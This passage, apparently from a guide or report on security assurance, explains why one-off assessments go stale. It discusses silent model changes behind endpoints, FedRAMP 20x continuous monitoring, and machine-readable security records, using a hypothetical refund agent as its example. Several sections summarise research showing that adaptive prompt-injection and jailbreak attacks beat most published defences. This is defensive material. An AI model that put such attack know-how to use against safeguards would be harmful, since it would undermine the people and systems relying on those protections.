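Standard formats make suppliers easier to compare because auditors judge each supplier against the same criteria. Buyers still need to check what each report covers. Under the original rules, a SOC 2 report could cover just one of five subjects, such as security or privacy, according to Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011).

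Finally, someone is accountable for the result of a one-off assessment. In a Type II report, the supplier's managers assert in writing that their description of the system is fair, and the auditor gives an opinion, according to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022). NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* says that a named team leader is accountable for each test under CHECK, the UK government's scheme for approving penetration testers. No one is accountable for a dashboard of automatic test results unless the organisation appoints someone.

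### When the system changes

Suppose testers examine the online shop's refund agent in January and confirm that it can only check orders and issue refunds. In March, a developer adds a tool that changes delivery addresses. The January report is still correct about the agent as it was then, but nobody has tested whether a customer could use the new tool to redirect someone else's parcel. Adding the tool is a *material change*, meaning one large enough that people need to review earlier evidence before relying on it again. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting would almost certainly not be a material change.

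Systems also *drift*, meaning they depart from their assessed state gradually or without anyone recording the change. Drift is harder to manage than a planned change because nobody knows that a review is due. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents from 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users on the social network X under altered standing instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

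Older figures from the payment card industry suggest that organisations can quickly fall out of compliance after passing an assessment. Businesses that handle card payments must follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Verizon, which assesses companies against it, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. According to its later reports, about 55% of organisations were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016 and 28% in 2019.

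These figures show that a pass was a poor guide to a company's compliance several months later. They do not show that most of the companies had become insecure, since a single unmet requirement makes a company non-compliant. The figures are also old and come from an earlier version of the standard.

### When the model behind the interface changes

Customers reach a hosted model through an *endpoint*, an address that can stay the same while the provider changes what runs behind it.

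Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes at providers that show customers the probabilities of the top candidates for each piece of text. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of each reply.

The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together. So the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24, and counted a change only if the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above normal for that endpoint.

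They found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

The researchers contacted four providers, and none confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have been harmless. It also works only on endpoints that reveal the probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway. The rate of 0.86 is therefore a rough estimate for a minority of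 services.

Facchini measured how an audit's result changed over a year. The audit tested for bias, not security, but it depended on a hosted model in the same way. Language models read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, again a year later, and again five weeks after that, with 248,400 requests in total.

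Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had each retired one, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. The survivor was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers choose because it is supposed to stay fixed. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before:

- In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. In 2026, the difference was €12,966.
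- In 2025, it gave more to founders with French names than to those with white American names. In 2026, this advantage had disappeared.
- Taken together, the nine differences that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005).

The third result is the strongest. None of the nine changes was significant on its own under the study's strictest test, so the evidence supports a shift in the overall pattern but not in any particular bias. A repeat of the audit five weeks later detected no further change.

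Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no record of a specific adjustment to GPT-4.1. The 2025 audit also did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, so the evidence that it tested the same version comes from the code that sent the requests.

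This does not necessarily conflict with the study by Chauvin and colleagues, which found no changes at OpenAI. They stopped monitoring in December 2025, nine months before Facchini's second audit, and their threshold was high enough to miss small changes.

Replacing a model can make an old result even more misleading. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them €9,403 more. An auditor who kept checking only the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk, even though it had mostly moved to the decision about whom to fund.

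Customers may get little warning before a provider replaces a model. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for a model in the study and gave about three. Google redirected requests for one version of Gemini to the next version but kept the old name available. It announced this in a changelog, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement.

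Some of the findings did last. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, across five developers' models. This general pattern held through 13 months of changes, but the exact size of the effect in one model did not. An organisation relying on a past assessment should therefore be most careful with precise measurements of a single model.

Customers who buy access through a reseller may not get the model they expect in the first place. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking factual questions at the limits of its knowledge, where its answers are consistent but sometimes wrong. In a controlled trial, the method caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Of 28 endpoints checked on six reseller platforms, seven did not match the model they were supposed to offer.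 Customers using those seven endpoints could learn very little from an assessment of that model.

### When attackers learn something new

A system can become less secure even if nobody changes it. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security* warns that technology secure at installation can become insecure once someone publishes a new vulnerability.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet, while testing AI models they had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time,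 but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

An auditor may have confirmed last year that a bank encrypts its records with an approved method. If that method is among those affected, the auditor's observation is still correct, because the bank uses the same method today, but the conclusion that the records are safe has become doubtful. No setting at the bank has changed, and checking its configuration would not have revealed the problem.

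The bank cannot yet tell whether the news affects it, because the companies did not name the algorithms. Meanwhile, it can list where it uses cryptography so that it can quickly find any affected systems once more details are public. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice on 2 December to organisations that run the country's most sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

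Defences for AI models have also failed against stronger attacks than the ones their developers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its rules. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

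Nasr and colleagues instead designed their attacks around each defence and kept revising them in response to the results. They used several automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on carefully arranged prompts had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but the adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time.

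*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from another retest. Zhan and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on eight published defences against indirect prompt injection, and all eight failed more than half the time.

These percentages do not predict how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, regardless of effort, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full knowledge of the model's internals. A criminal with less time and information might give up.

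The defences were just as weak when they passed their first tests. The claim "this filter stops prompt injection" was never true, even though "this filter stopped 99% of the attacks on this list" remains true after the retest. An assessor can therefore make a result last longer by claiming only what the tests showed. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it relies on and to lapse when an important assumption fails.

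### The chance that nothing has changed

An organisation that knows how often material changes happen can estimate how likely an old result is to still be current. If material changes happen at random, four times a year on average, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e⁻⁴ᵗ. That chance falls below half after 63 days, and is about 37% after 90 days and 2% after a year.

The figure of four a year is an assumption, but the shop could easily reach it. The shop might make two material changes to its refund agent in a year, its provider might change the model once, and attackers might discover one relevant new technique. All four events count toward the total because any one of them would make a review necessary.

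The table compares this assumption with two of the rates that Chauvin and colleagues measured.

| Changes per year | No change after 30 days | After 90 days | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (average endpoint) | 93% | 81% | 42% | 8% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 83% | 58% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 4 (assumed) | 72% | 37% | 2% | Almost zero |

The measured rates include changes that may not have been material. They also cover only the model, leaving out the customer's own changes and attackers' discoveries. Even at the lowest rate, a three-year cycle would usually outlast the model the assessors examined.

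A 2% chance that nothing has changed does not mean a 98% chance that the system is insecure, because the controls may well still work after most material changes. The formula also assumes that changes are independent, but they often come in groups, for instance when a company launches a new product. Quiet periods then last longer than the formula predicts.

An organisation should use the estimate only for changes it cannot see. If the shop's developers release a new version of the agent on the first day of each quarter, the shop knows exactly when its last test no longer applies to the version in use. How often it should repeat the test also depends on the cost of the test and the harm an undetected failure could do.

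### What 25 clean tests show

A result can also be weaker than it looks on the day of the assessment. Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 25 false claims and it rejects them all. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 25 correct rejections in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵. An exact two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

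(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 13.7%

An agent that accepts more than one false claim in eight could therefore still get a perfect score. (The limit here would be 11.3% if the whole 5% were put at one end, as in the calculation for the shop's filter and its 500 attacks.) With 100 clean tests, the two-sided limit falls to 3.6%, and the tester needs 368 clean tests to bring it below 1%.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the claims the agent will face in use. If all 25 are slight variations on one claim about a broken kettle, they provide little more evidence than one test.

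The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, where Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring its endpoints. If changes arrive at random, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.53 per endpoint per year, or roughly one every two years. It gives customers some evidence for choosing OpenAI for its stability, but not enough to assume that its models never change.

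## How does continuous verification work?

Continuous verification splits an assessment into many small tests and repeats each one on a schedule and whenever the system changes. If a script tests the refund agent's spending limit every night, for example, the shop never has to rely on a result more than a day old. The US government has published guidance on continuous monitoring since 2011, and FedRAMP now builds its approval of cloud services around repeated automatic tests. These methods miss much of what can go wrong in an AI system, so its owner has to use other methods too.

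### Monitoring and ongoing authorization

*Continuous monitoring* is the ongoing collection of signals about a system and its controls. "Continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, as Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues explain in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2011), usually called NIST SP 800-137. Even the fastest tool takes readings at separate moments. The guide describes six steps: an organisation chooses a strategy, decides what to measure and how often, collects the data, analyses it, responds to problems and reviews the monitoring programme.

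An organisation checks each control on its own schedule. Server settings change constantly, so it should check them often, preferably automatically. Its rules for vetting new staff may stay the same for years and need far fewer checks. Parts of a single control can also need different schedules. In account management, the list of account types rarely changes, but people often leave and someone has to close their accounts. Dempsey and colleagues also recommend more frequent checks for high-impact systems, for controls with known weaknesses and after news of a relevant attack.

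Monitoring data can mislead if nobody has assessed the controls that produce it. If a company counts the intruders its login system blocks each day, a falling count could mean that there are fewer attacks or that the system no longer detects them. Dempsey and colleagues compare data from unassessed controls to readings from a "broken or uncalibrated scale".

Federal agencies begin with a full assessment. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) sets two conditions for moving a system to ongoing authorization. An official must first have authorized the system after a review of all its controls, and a working programme must monitor all those controls. The official then signs a new authorization that removes the old end date, and reviews new results at agreed intervals.

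For moderate- and high-impact systems, an impartial party must produce or analyse those results. People must also check by hand whatever the tools cannot test. If the risk rises above the agreed limit, the official can order a new authorization, with either a full review or one limited to whatever caused the increase.

### The working cycle

The shop can verify its refund limit in five steps:

1. State a claim that a test could disprove. "The payment system rejects any refund above $50" will do, but "refunds are secure" is too vague.
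2. Attach a test and define failure in advance. A script requests a refund of $50.01 straight from the payment system, using a test account. The claim fails if the system pays.
3. Run the test on a schedule and after changes. The script runs every night and whenever someone updates the payment system.
4. Record the result, with the date and the versions of the software and the test.
5. Act on a failure. The script switches off the agent's refunds and alerts a named engineer, who fixes the fault and runs the test again.

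Tests also break. If the script crashed last Tuesday, it has reported no failures since, and a reader could mistake that for evidence that the control works. The shop should treat a missing result as a failure. It should also plant a fault now and then, for instance by raising the limit to $60 on a test copy, to check that the alarm goes off. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) similarly requires cloud providers to treat a failure in their process for finding vulnerabilities as a vulnerability.

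The interval between tests limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the shop tests every seven days, a permanent fault that starts at a random time lasts three and a half days on average before a test finds it, and never more than seven. Tests can miss a temporary fault entirely. If an engineer switches a filter off for one day, a weekly test has a one-in-seven chance of running while it is off. A test that starts automatically whenever someone changes the filter's settings would catch this, if the shop's systems detect the change.

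### FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators

FedRAMP's 20x route applies this cycle to commercial cloud services. Its claims are called *Key Security Indicators*, and each one describes an outcome that a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them in ten areas, five of them optional. Four examples, in simpler words:

- Each user or device can reach only the resources it needs.
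- The provider logs and monitors changes to the service.
- Where reasonable, staff make changes by installing a new approved version instead of editing the running system.
- Software manages the settings of machines, and the provider keeps reviewing those settings for drift.

An indicator is much broader than a control. For example, FedRAMP links its indicator on access to more than 50 entries in SP 800-53. In May 2026, FedRAMP shortened its list of 60 indicators, mostly by merging some and moving ten into its general rules. FedRAMP warns in its *Changelog* (2026) that having few indicators doesn't mean providers have few duties, since more than 150 other rules also apply.

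The provider decides how to test each indicator. For the access indicator, a script could compare everyone's permissions with an approved list. Another could log in as an ordinary user and try to open files that user should not see.

The table lists the main duties on the 20x route, where "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Class B is meant for most low-impact systems, Class C extends to moderate-impact systems, and Class D extends to high-impact ones.

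| Duty | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated methods for each indicator | Should have at least 1 | Must have at least 2 | Must have at least 4 |
| History of results for each indicator | Should supply it | Must cover at least 6 months | Must cover at least 18 months |
| Checks of machine-based resources, such as servers | Must run every 7 days | Must run every 3 days | No interval given |
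| Checks of other resources, such as written procedures | Must run every 3 months | Must run every 3 months | Must run every 3 months |
| Drift detection: searches for weaknesses in resources likely to drift | Should run every month | Should run every 14 days | Should run every 7 days |
| The same searches in resources unlikely to drift | Should run every 6 months | Should run every month | Should run every month |

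The interval for Class D is probably missing because 20x is not yet fully open at that level. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that FedRAMP planned a Class D pilot for the first half of fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). On the older route, providers in Classes C and D need to check their machines only once a month.

Despite the history requirement, a new service with no past results can get its first certification if it has the means to collect results and agrees to do so. An agency that buys a newly certified Class D service may therefore see far less than 18 months of data.

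Extra methods help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose one method misses 10% of faults and another misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only 2% of the time. If both read the same out-of-date list, that figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second method would add nothing. Srivastava uses the same limits for pairs of controls that nobody has shown to be independent. FedRAMP sets a minimum number of methods but not how much they must differ, so a provider could meet the minimum with several scripts that all miss the same faults.

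### What the pilot found

FedRAMP tested the indicators on moderate-level services before opening the route to everyone. FedRAMP (2026) reports that this pilot, called Phase 2, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP limited the first group to three participants, which received pilot authorizations on 6 March. Six more providers had received theirs by 27 April.

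Providers built the automatic tests into tools they already used. Reviews went faster when providers defined failure clearly, when the assessor had examined the tests' code, and when the assessor's comments appeared beside the results. Results that covered a longer period gave reviewers more confidence than a single reading.

Assessors liked working closely with providers, but they were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover. This is a serious gap because one assessor might read a script and accept its output, while another might try to break into the service.

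The pilot is modest evidence for the method. FedRAMP was judging its own programme, and its recap does not measure whether the services became more secure. The participants were also a select group: companies that had passed an earlier pilot, AI services FedRAMP had prioritised, and services for critical needs such as compliance tools. There is even less experience with the final rules. Will (2026) reported in November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, that Perplexity, an AI company, was the first to receive Class C certification under the full 20x process.

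### Faster repairs from December 2026

Finding a fault does little good until someone acts on it. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let them postpone work on less dangerous ones. The order, BOD 26-04, sorts flaws by four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
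- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them total or only partial control?

Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, explains that CISA's order gives agencies three days to fix a flaw that attackers have already exploited and that gives them total control. Agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA issued the order partly because AI has increased the number of known flaws and left defenders less time to fix them.

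The order does not bind cloud providers directly, but FedRAMP responded by making its new vulnerability rules mandatory on 7 December 2026 instead of in June 2027, as planned. FedRAMP (2026) judged that the monthly scans used by most providers on its older route were insufficient. A provider that is not ready by the December deadline can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

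The shortest deadlines apply to flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, are likely to exploit and could use to badly harm an agency. Providers should reduce the danger from such a flaw within four days in Class B, two days in Class C and 12 hours in Class D. A provider can meet the deadline with a temporary measure, such as cutting off access to the affected server, and install the permanent fix later.

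These times are recommendations, but FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that companies that cannot fix exploitable flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies. He was responding to some companies' objections that they lacked the resources to fix such flaws within days, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

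The new rules also define a vulnerability so broadly that an out-of-date description of a control counts as one, and the provider must find and correct it like any other. FedRAMP recommends automatically testing samples of anything new or significantly changed, which brings the rules close to the full working cycle.

### What these checks see of an AI system

None of the 46 indicators mentions AI models, prompts or agents. If the online shop tested itself against them, it would catch ordinary security failures around the refund agent but could miss failures in the agent's behaviour.

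| What goes wrong | Would checks based on the indicators find it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer opens the order database to the internet | Yes, in a review of network settings |
| Someone edits the agent's prompt on the live server | Only if the shop treats the prompt as one of the service's settings |
| The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Probably not, because the supply-chain checks look mainly for known vulnerabilities |
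| The agent begins to obey instructions hidden in messages | No, because every setting is still correct |

FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include an agent that follows instructions from strangers, and a careful provider would test for this. But the indicators do not specify such a test, so two AI companies could do very different amounts of testing and both be certified. A buyer should therefore ask an AI provider for the results of its tests of attacks against the model, as well as its certificate.

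### What an AI system needs in addition

The owner first needs to know which system the test results apply to. *Pinning* a model means requesting one dated version instead of whichever is newest. The shop should also save the model name returned with every answer, which Facchini's 2025 audit failed to do. Srivastava extends pinning to every other part of the configured system, and a script can compare each part with the approved version every night.

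Pinning cannot rule out changes on the provider's side, since Facchini found that even a dated version of GPT-4.1 gave different results a year later. The shop can send the model the same short set of questions every day and investigate if the pattern of answers changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors confirm that the model they examine is the one in use, starting at the second of four AI Assurance Levels.

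The shop next runs repeated tests of the agent's behaviour, including attacks. A model's answers vary, so the shop has to compare rates instead of single results. Suppose it sends 100 independent attacks to a test copy of the agent every night, and 2% normally succeed. If the alarm sounds at seven or more successes, chance alone will set it off on about 0.4% of nights, or once or twice a year. If the true rate jumps to 10%, the alarm has an 88% chance of sounding on the first night. If the rate rises only to 4%, that chance is about 11% a night, so the alarm would take about nine nights on average to sound. Adding up a week's results would make small changes easier to detect.

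Some of the attacks should stay the same so that results from different months are comparable. The shop should keep replacing the others, because the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat defences that had done well against fixed lists of attacks.

Tool permissions are simpler to test. A script uses the agent's credentials to attempt every action the agent must not take, such as opening another customer's order. It also compares the list of available tools with the approved list. One clear refusal for each forbidden action is usually enough, until someone changes a tool or a permission.

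Finally, someone has to watch what the agent does in use. An agent might send a customer a polite and correct reply after looking up a stranger's address. Srivastava therefore evaluates the whole sequence of actions, including the documents the agent read, the tools it called and the approvals it obtained. He counts events such as unauthorized actions and irreversible actions taken without human approval. Even after 60 test runs without a violation, the violation rate could be up to 6%, using the same two-sided calculation as for the 25 clean tests.

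The shop should take its record of refunds from the payment system, because the agent's own account of its actions could be wrong. It could then set an alarm for unusual totals or for many claims from new accounts. But monitoring cannot replace testing the controls. If the agent has never come near its daily refund cap, the log looks the same whether or not the cap works, so someone still has to try to exceed it.

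### Matching the schedule to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose three rhythms for auditing the most capable AI systems, depending on how fast the subject of each claim changes.

| What the claim depends on | Examples | Suitable schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving parts of the organisation | Governance, safety culture | A deep assessment every six or 12 months |
| Separate events | Training runs, releases, incidents | A review after each event |
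| Fast-moving behaviour | Model responses, settings, how people use the system | Automatic monitoring all the time |

This extends the older federal idea that the most changeable controls need the most frequent checks. It would also help an ordinary business. The shop might review who is responsible for the agent only once a year, since interviewing managers every night would waste time. It might retest the agent whenever it adds a tool and monitor refunds constantly. A yearly test of a hosted model could miss several versions.

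The schedule should not depend on speed alone. Brundage and colleagues would also consider how much a change affects the risk and how uncertain the evidence is. Srivastava gives more weight to consequences. In his top tier, for severe risks with weak controls or doubtful evidence, software checks for warning signs daily, people review the results weekly, and staff retest controls monthly. An authorization lasts no more than 90 days. In the lowest tier, the automatic checks are monthly and everything else happens once a year. He offers these intervals as examples, without data showing that they are the right ones.

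### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want certificates, like audit findings, to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and the changes that would require a new review. After any such change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it.

Other industries already use versions of this idea. If an aviation company changes so that it no longer meets the requirements for its approval, it has to apply to amend that approval. This is harder for AI because companies update their systems more often, and a change in behaviour can be subtle or gradual. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on which changes to an AI system are material. They place automatic downgrading in their third assurance level. In January 2026,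 they considered that level not yet feasible, but possibly achievable by early 2027 with enough investment.

The usefulness of such certificates would depend largely on how a material change is defined. If the definition is too loose, a certificate will stay valid after changes that matter, but if it is too strict, customers will see so many warnings that they start ignoring them. Suppose the refund agent undergoes four material changes a year and each review takes three weeks. A certificate for the whole system would then be in doubt for 12 weeks, almost a quarter of the year.

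### Retesting only what a change affects

Most changes affect only part of the evidence. FedRAMP already makes some use of this. If a provider applies with an independent assessment that is more than three but no more than nine months old, an assessor can review what has changed since that assessment instead of starting again.

Srivastava's R-BED, published in November 2026, turns the idea into a general rule. A register lists each piece of evidence, the parts of the system it depends on, and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When one of those parts changes, the size of the change determines the effect on the evidence.

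| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorization until a set deadline, but the organisation cannot use it for new decisions, such as giving an agent more authority. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports anything, so any claim that depended on it becomes unresolved and the responsible official has to reconsider the authorization.

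R-BED is an untested proposal, and Srivastava illustrates it with invented test results for a refund agent he also invented. Applying it to the shop's $1,000 version of the agent still makes the reasoning clear. Suppose the provider retires the agent's model and the shop has to switch to a substantially different one.

| Evidence from before the update | Dependency on the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
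| The agent rejected all 368 false claims in a test | Critical | Invalid |
| An employee rejected 19 of 20 false claims | Relevant, because the new model may pass on different cases | Retest |
| The alarm for unusual refund totals went off in a drill | Peripheral | Review |
| The payment system rejected a request for $1,000.01 sent straight to it | None | No effect |
| The order database refused to return another customer's order | None | No effect |

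The shop no longer has evidence that the agent can recognise a false claim, but it still knows that no single refund can exceed $1,000. It could limit the new model to preparing claims for an employee, then restore automatic refunds once the model passes the test. If the provider gives enough notice, the shop can avoid the gap by testing the new model before switching.

Srivastava reaches a stricter result for his own refund agent. After a major model update, one of his four pieces of evidence becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected. The evidence that a server blocks refunds above the limit becomes invalid because he lists it as critically dependent on the model. The shop sent its test request straight to the payment system, so it has good reason to leave the model off its list of dependencies. Srivastava describes his dependencies as assumptions, and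 someone at every organisation would have to make similar judgements.

As a safeguard against empty dependency lists, R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a piece of evidence has no declared dependencies. But if a list looks complete and omits an important dependency, old evidence would stay in use when it should not. A long series of patches could have the same effect unless the organisation caps their total. Srivastava does not know how much work maintaining the register for a large system would take.

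It is also hard for the shop to decide whether an update to a hosted model is minor or major. The version number is a poor guide, since a small update can change how the model handles the requests that matter to the shop. Running the behavioural tests on both versions would give a better answer. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the register will keep listing the old evidence as valid until the shop's daily questions or nightly attacks reveal the change.

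## Can documentation keep up with a changing system?

Documentation can keep up with the parts of a system that software can read, such as settings, versions and test results. It tends to fall behind on matters that need human judgement, such as why managers accepted a risk. *Living documentation* means security records that people or machines update as the system changes. Studies of published AI documentation find large gaps even before it has had time to go out of date.

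### From written plans to generated records

US agencies have described their security controls in *system security plans* since the late 1980s. Each plan describes how a system meets each control in its baseline, and an assessor reads these descriptions. NIST reviewed the early plans in 1990 and could not tell whether agencies used them for planning or had written them only to satisfy the requirement. FedRAMP recounted this history in an early 2026 proposal and called its own plans at best a minor improvement on a format that NIST published in 1998.

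Such a passage doesn't update automatically when the system it describes changes. Suppose the online shop's plan gives the refund agent's limit as $50. If the managers raise the limit to $1,000, the plan is wrong until someone remembers to edit it. A script that copies the limit from the payment system every night would correct the plan by the next morning.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that documentation written by hand after development can quickly go out of date. It calls the growing gap between code and documentation "code–document drift". One remedy it describes is DocML, a tool that prompts developers to record information while they write code.

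FedRAMP encourages providers to replace written accounts with *deterministic telemetry*, meaning data taken directly from an authoritative source that someone else could collect again with the same result. The definition in FedRAMP (2026) excludes anything written by generative AI. A language model asked to describe a server's settings could write a fluent description of settings the server does not have.

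### One control as a machine-readable record

Software from different organisations can exchange these records only if it uses a shared format. In 2016, NIST and FedRAMP began developing one called the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). An OSCAL security plan links to the system's control baseline, so software can confirm that every control in the plan exists in the baseline. Other OSCAL files hold assessment results and unresolved risks. According to NIST's *OSCAL Implementation Layer*, a file must get a new identifier and time stamp whenever its content changes, which lets other programs detect the change. Some tools write OSCAL files, including one described in Lula's *OSCAL* that runs checks and records each control as satisfied or not satisfied.

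A record of the refund agent's limit needs four entries:

| Part of the record | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The payment system rejects any refund above $1,000 | A person |
| Source of truth | The limit in the running payment system, now $1,000 | A script |
| Last check | 5 December 2026, 02:00: the system rejected a request for $1,000.01 | A script |
| Owner | The head of payments | A person |

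FedRAMP now has its own formats, which use JSON, a common text format for labelled data. In the format from FedRAMP (2026), the claim would go under "implementation" and the result of the check under "evidence", with its location and the date it was last updated. The format has no field for the owner of a single control. Instead, the provider names one official accountable for its whole package of records. OSCAL can attach a responsible role to each control, which is more useful to an engineer who finds a fault.

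Software can confirm that a record has the right fields, but the entries may still be false. For example, FedRAMP's format accepts a screenshot as evidence, and the screenshot may be months old.

Providers have been slow to adopt OSCAL. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations on its older route in 2025 and received no submissions in the format. It then proposed to revoke the certification of any provider on that route that had not switched to machine-readable records by the end of September 2027. Most commenters had deep concerns about the complexity of converting years of manual work, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). FedRAMP gave providers more time in response.

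### The Security Decision Record

In June 2026, FedRAMP replaced the system security plan with a *Security Decision Record*, which providers must supply in both JSON and human-readable form. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to explain how it follows each applicable rule. The provider must also confirm that its measure suits the rule and, separately, that the measure is in place and working. An independent assessor then checks both points, and the record includes any reply the provider makes to the assessor's comments.

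A provider that does not follow a rule must explain why and state the resulting risk to customers, and a senior official must accept the reason. An agency can therefore see a decision that a vague paragraph in a traditional plan might have obscured.

How often providers must update their records depends on their FedRAMP route. For the 20x route, FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) requires a complete, current package at least every month in Class B, every two weeks in Class C and every week in Class D. The older route allows up to a year between updates in Classes B and C and up to six months in Class D. FedRAMP describes these older limits as the worst case for customers.

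FedRAMP sensibly counts an out-of-date control statement as a vulnerability. If the record still lists a server as cut off from the internet after an engineer has connected it, staff who trust the record may postpone an urgent repair.

But outdated sentences rarely give attackers a way in, so most will rank among the least urgent vulnerabilities. For the lowest-impact flaws with a set deadline, FedRAMP recommends a fix within 192 days if attackers are unlikely to exploit them. A 20x provider must update its package much sooner than that anyway. The rule could matter more on the older route, where a year can pass between updates. But services already certified there do not need a Security Decision Record until August 2027 at the earliest, and the rule has little to apply to until they adopt one.

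### Records made for AI systems

AI developers and regulators have added several records of their own.

| Record | What it describes | What triggers an update | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, training data, test results and limits | Usually a new release, at the developer's choice | Often only the developer |
| System card | A model together with some of its safeguards | Usually a new release, at the developer's choice | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
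| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets, software and licences in a system | Each new version, if software generates the list | Software checks the format, and customers can check the contents |
| Safety case | The argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use | A material change, or evidence against one of the claims | Whoever approves the system |
| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | A high-risk system's design, testing and security | Any change that makes it inaccurate | The provider, an independent body for some products, and authorities on request |
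| Model report under the EU code | The risks of one of the most capable models, and the reasons for accepting them | New grounds to doubt those reasons, and usually the passing of six months | The European Commission's AI Office |

Model and system cards are poor substitutes for a security plan. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards focus on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as login checks, isolation, logging and limits on use. The paper calls for living system cards that would list each release's updates and the hazards it fixed, much as a changelog does for ordinary software.

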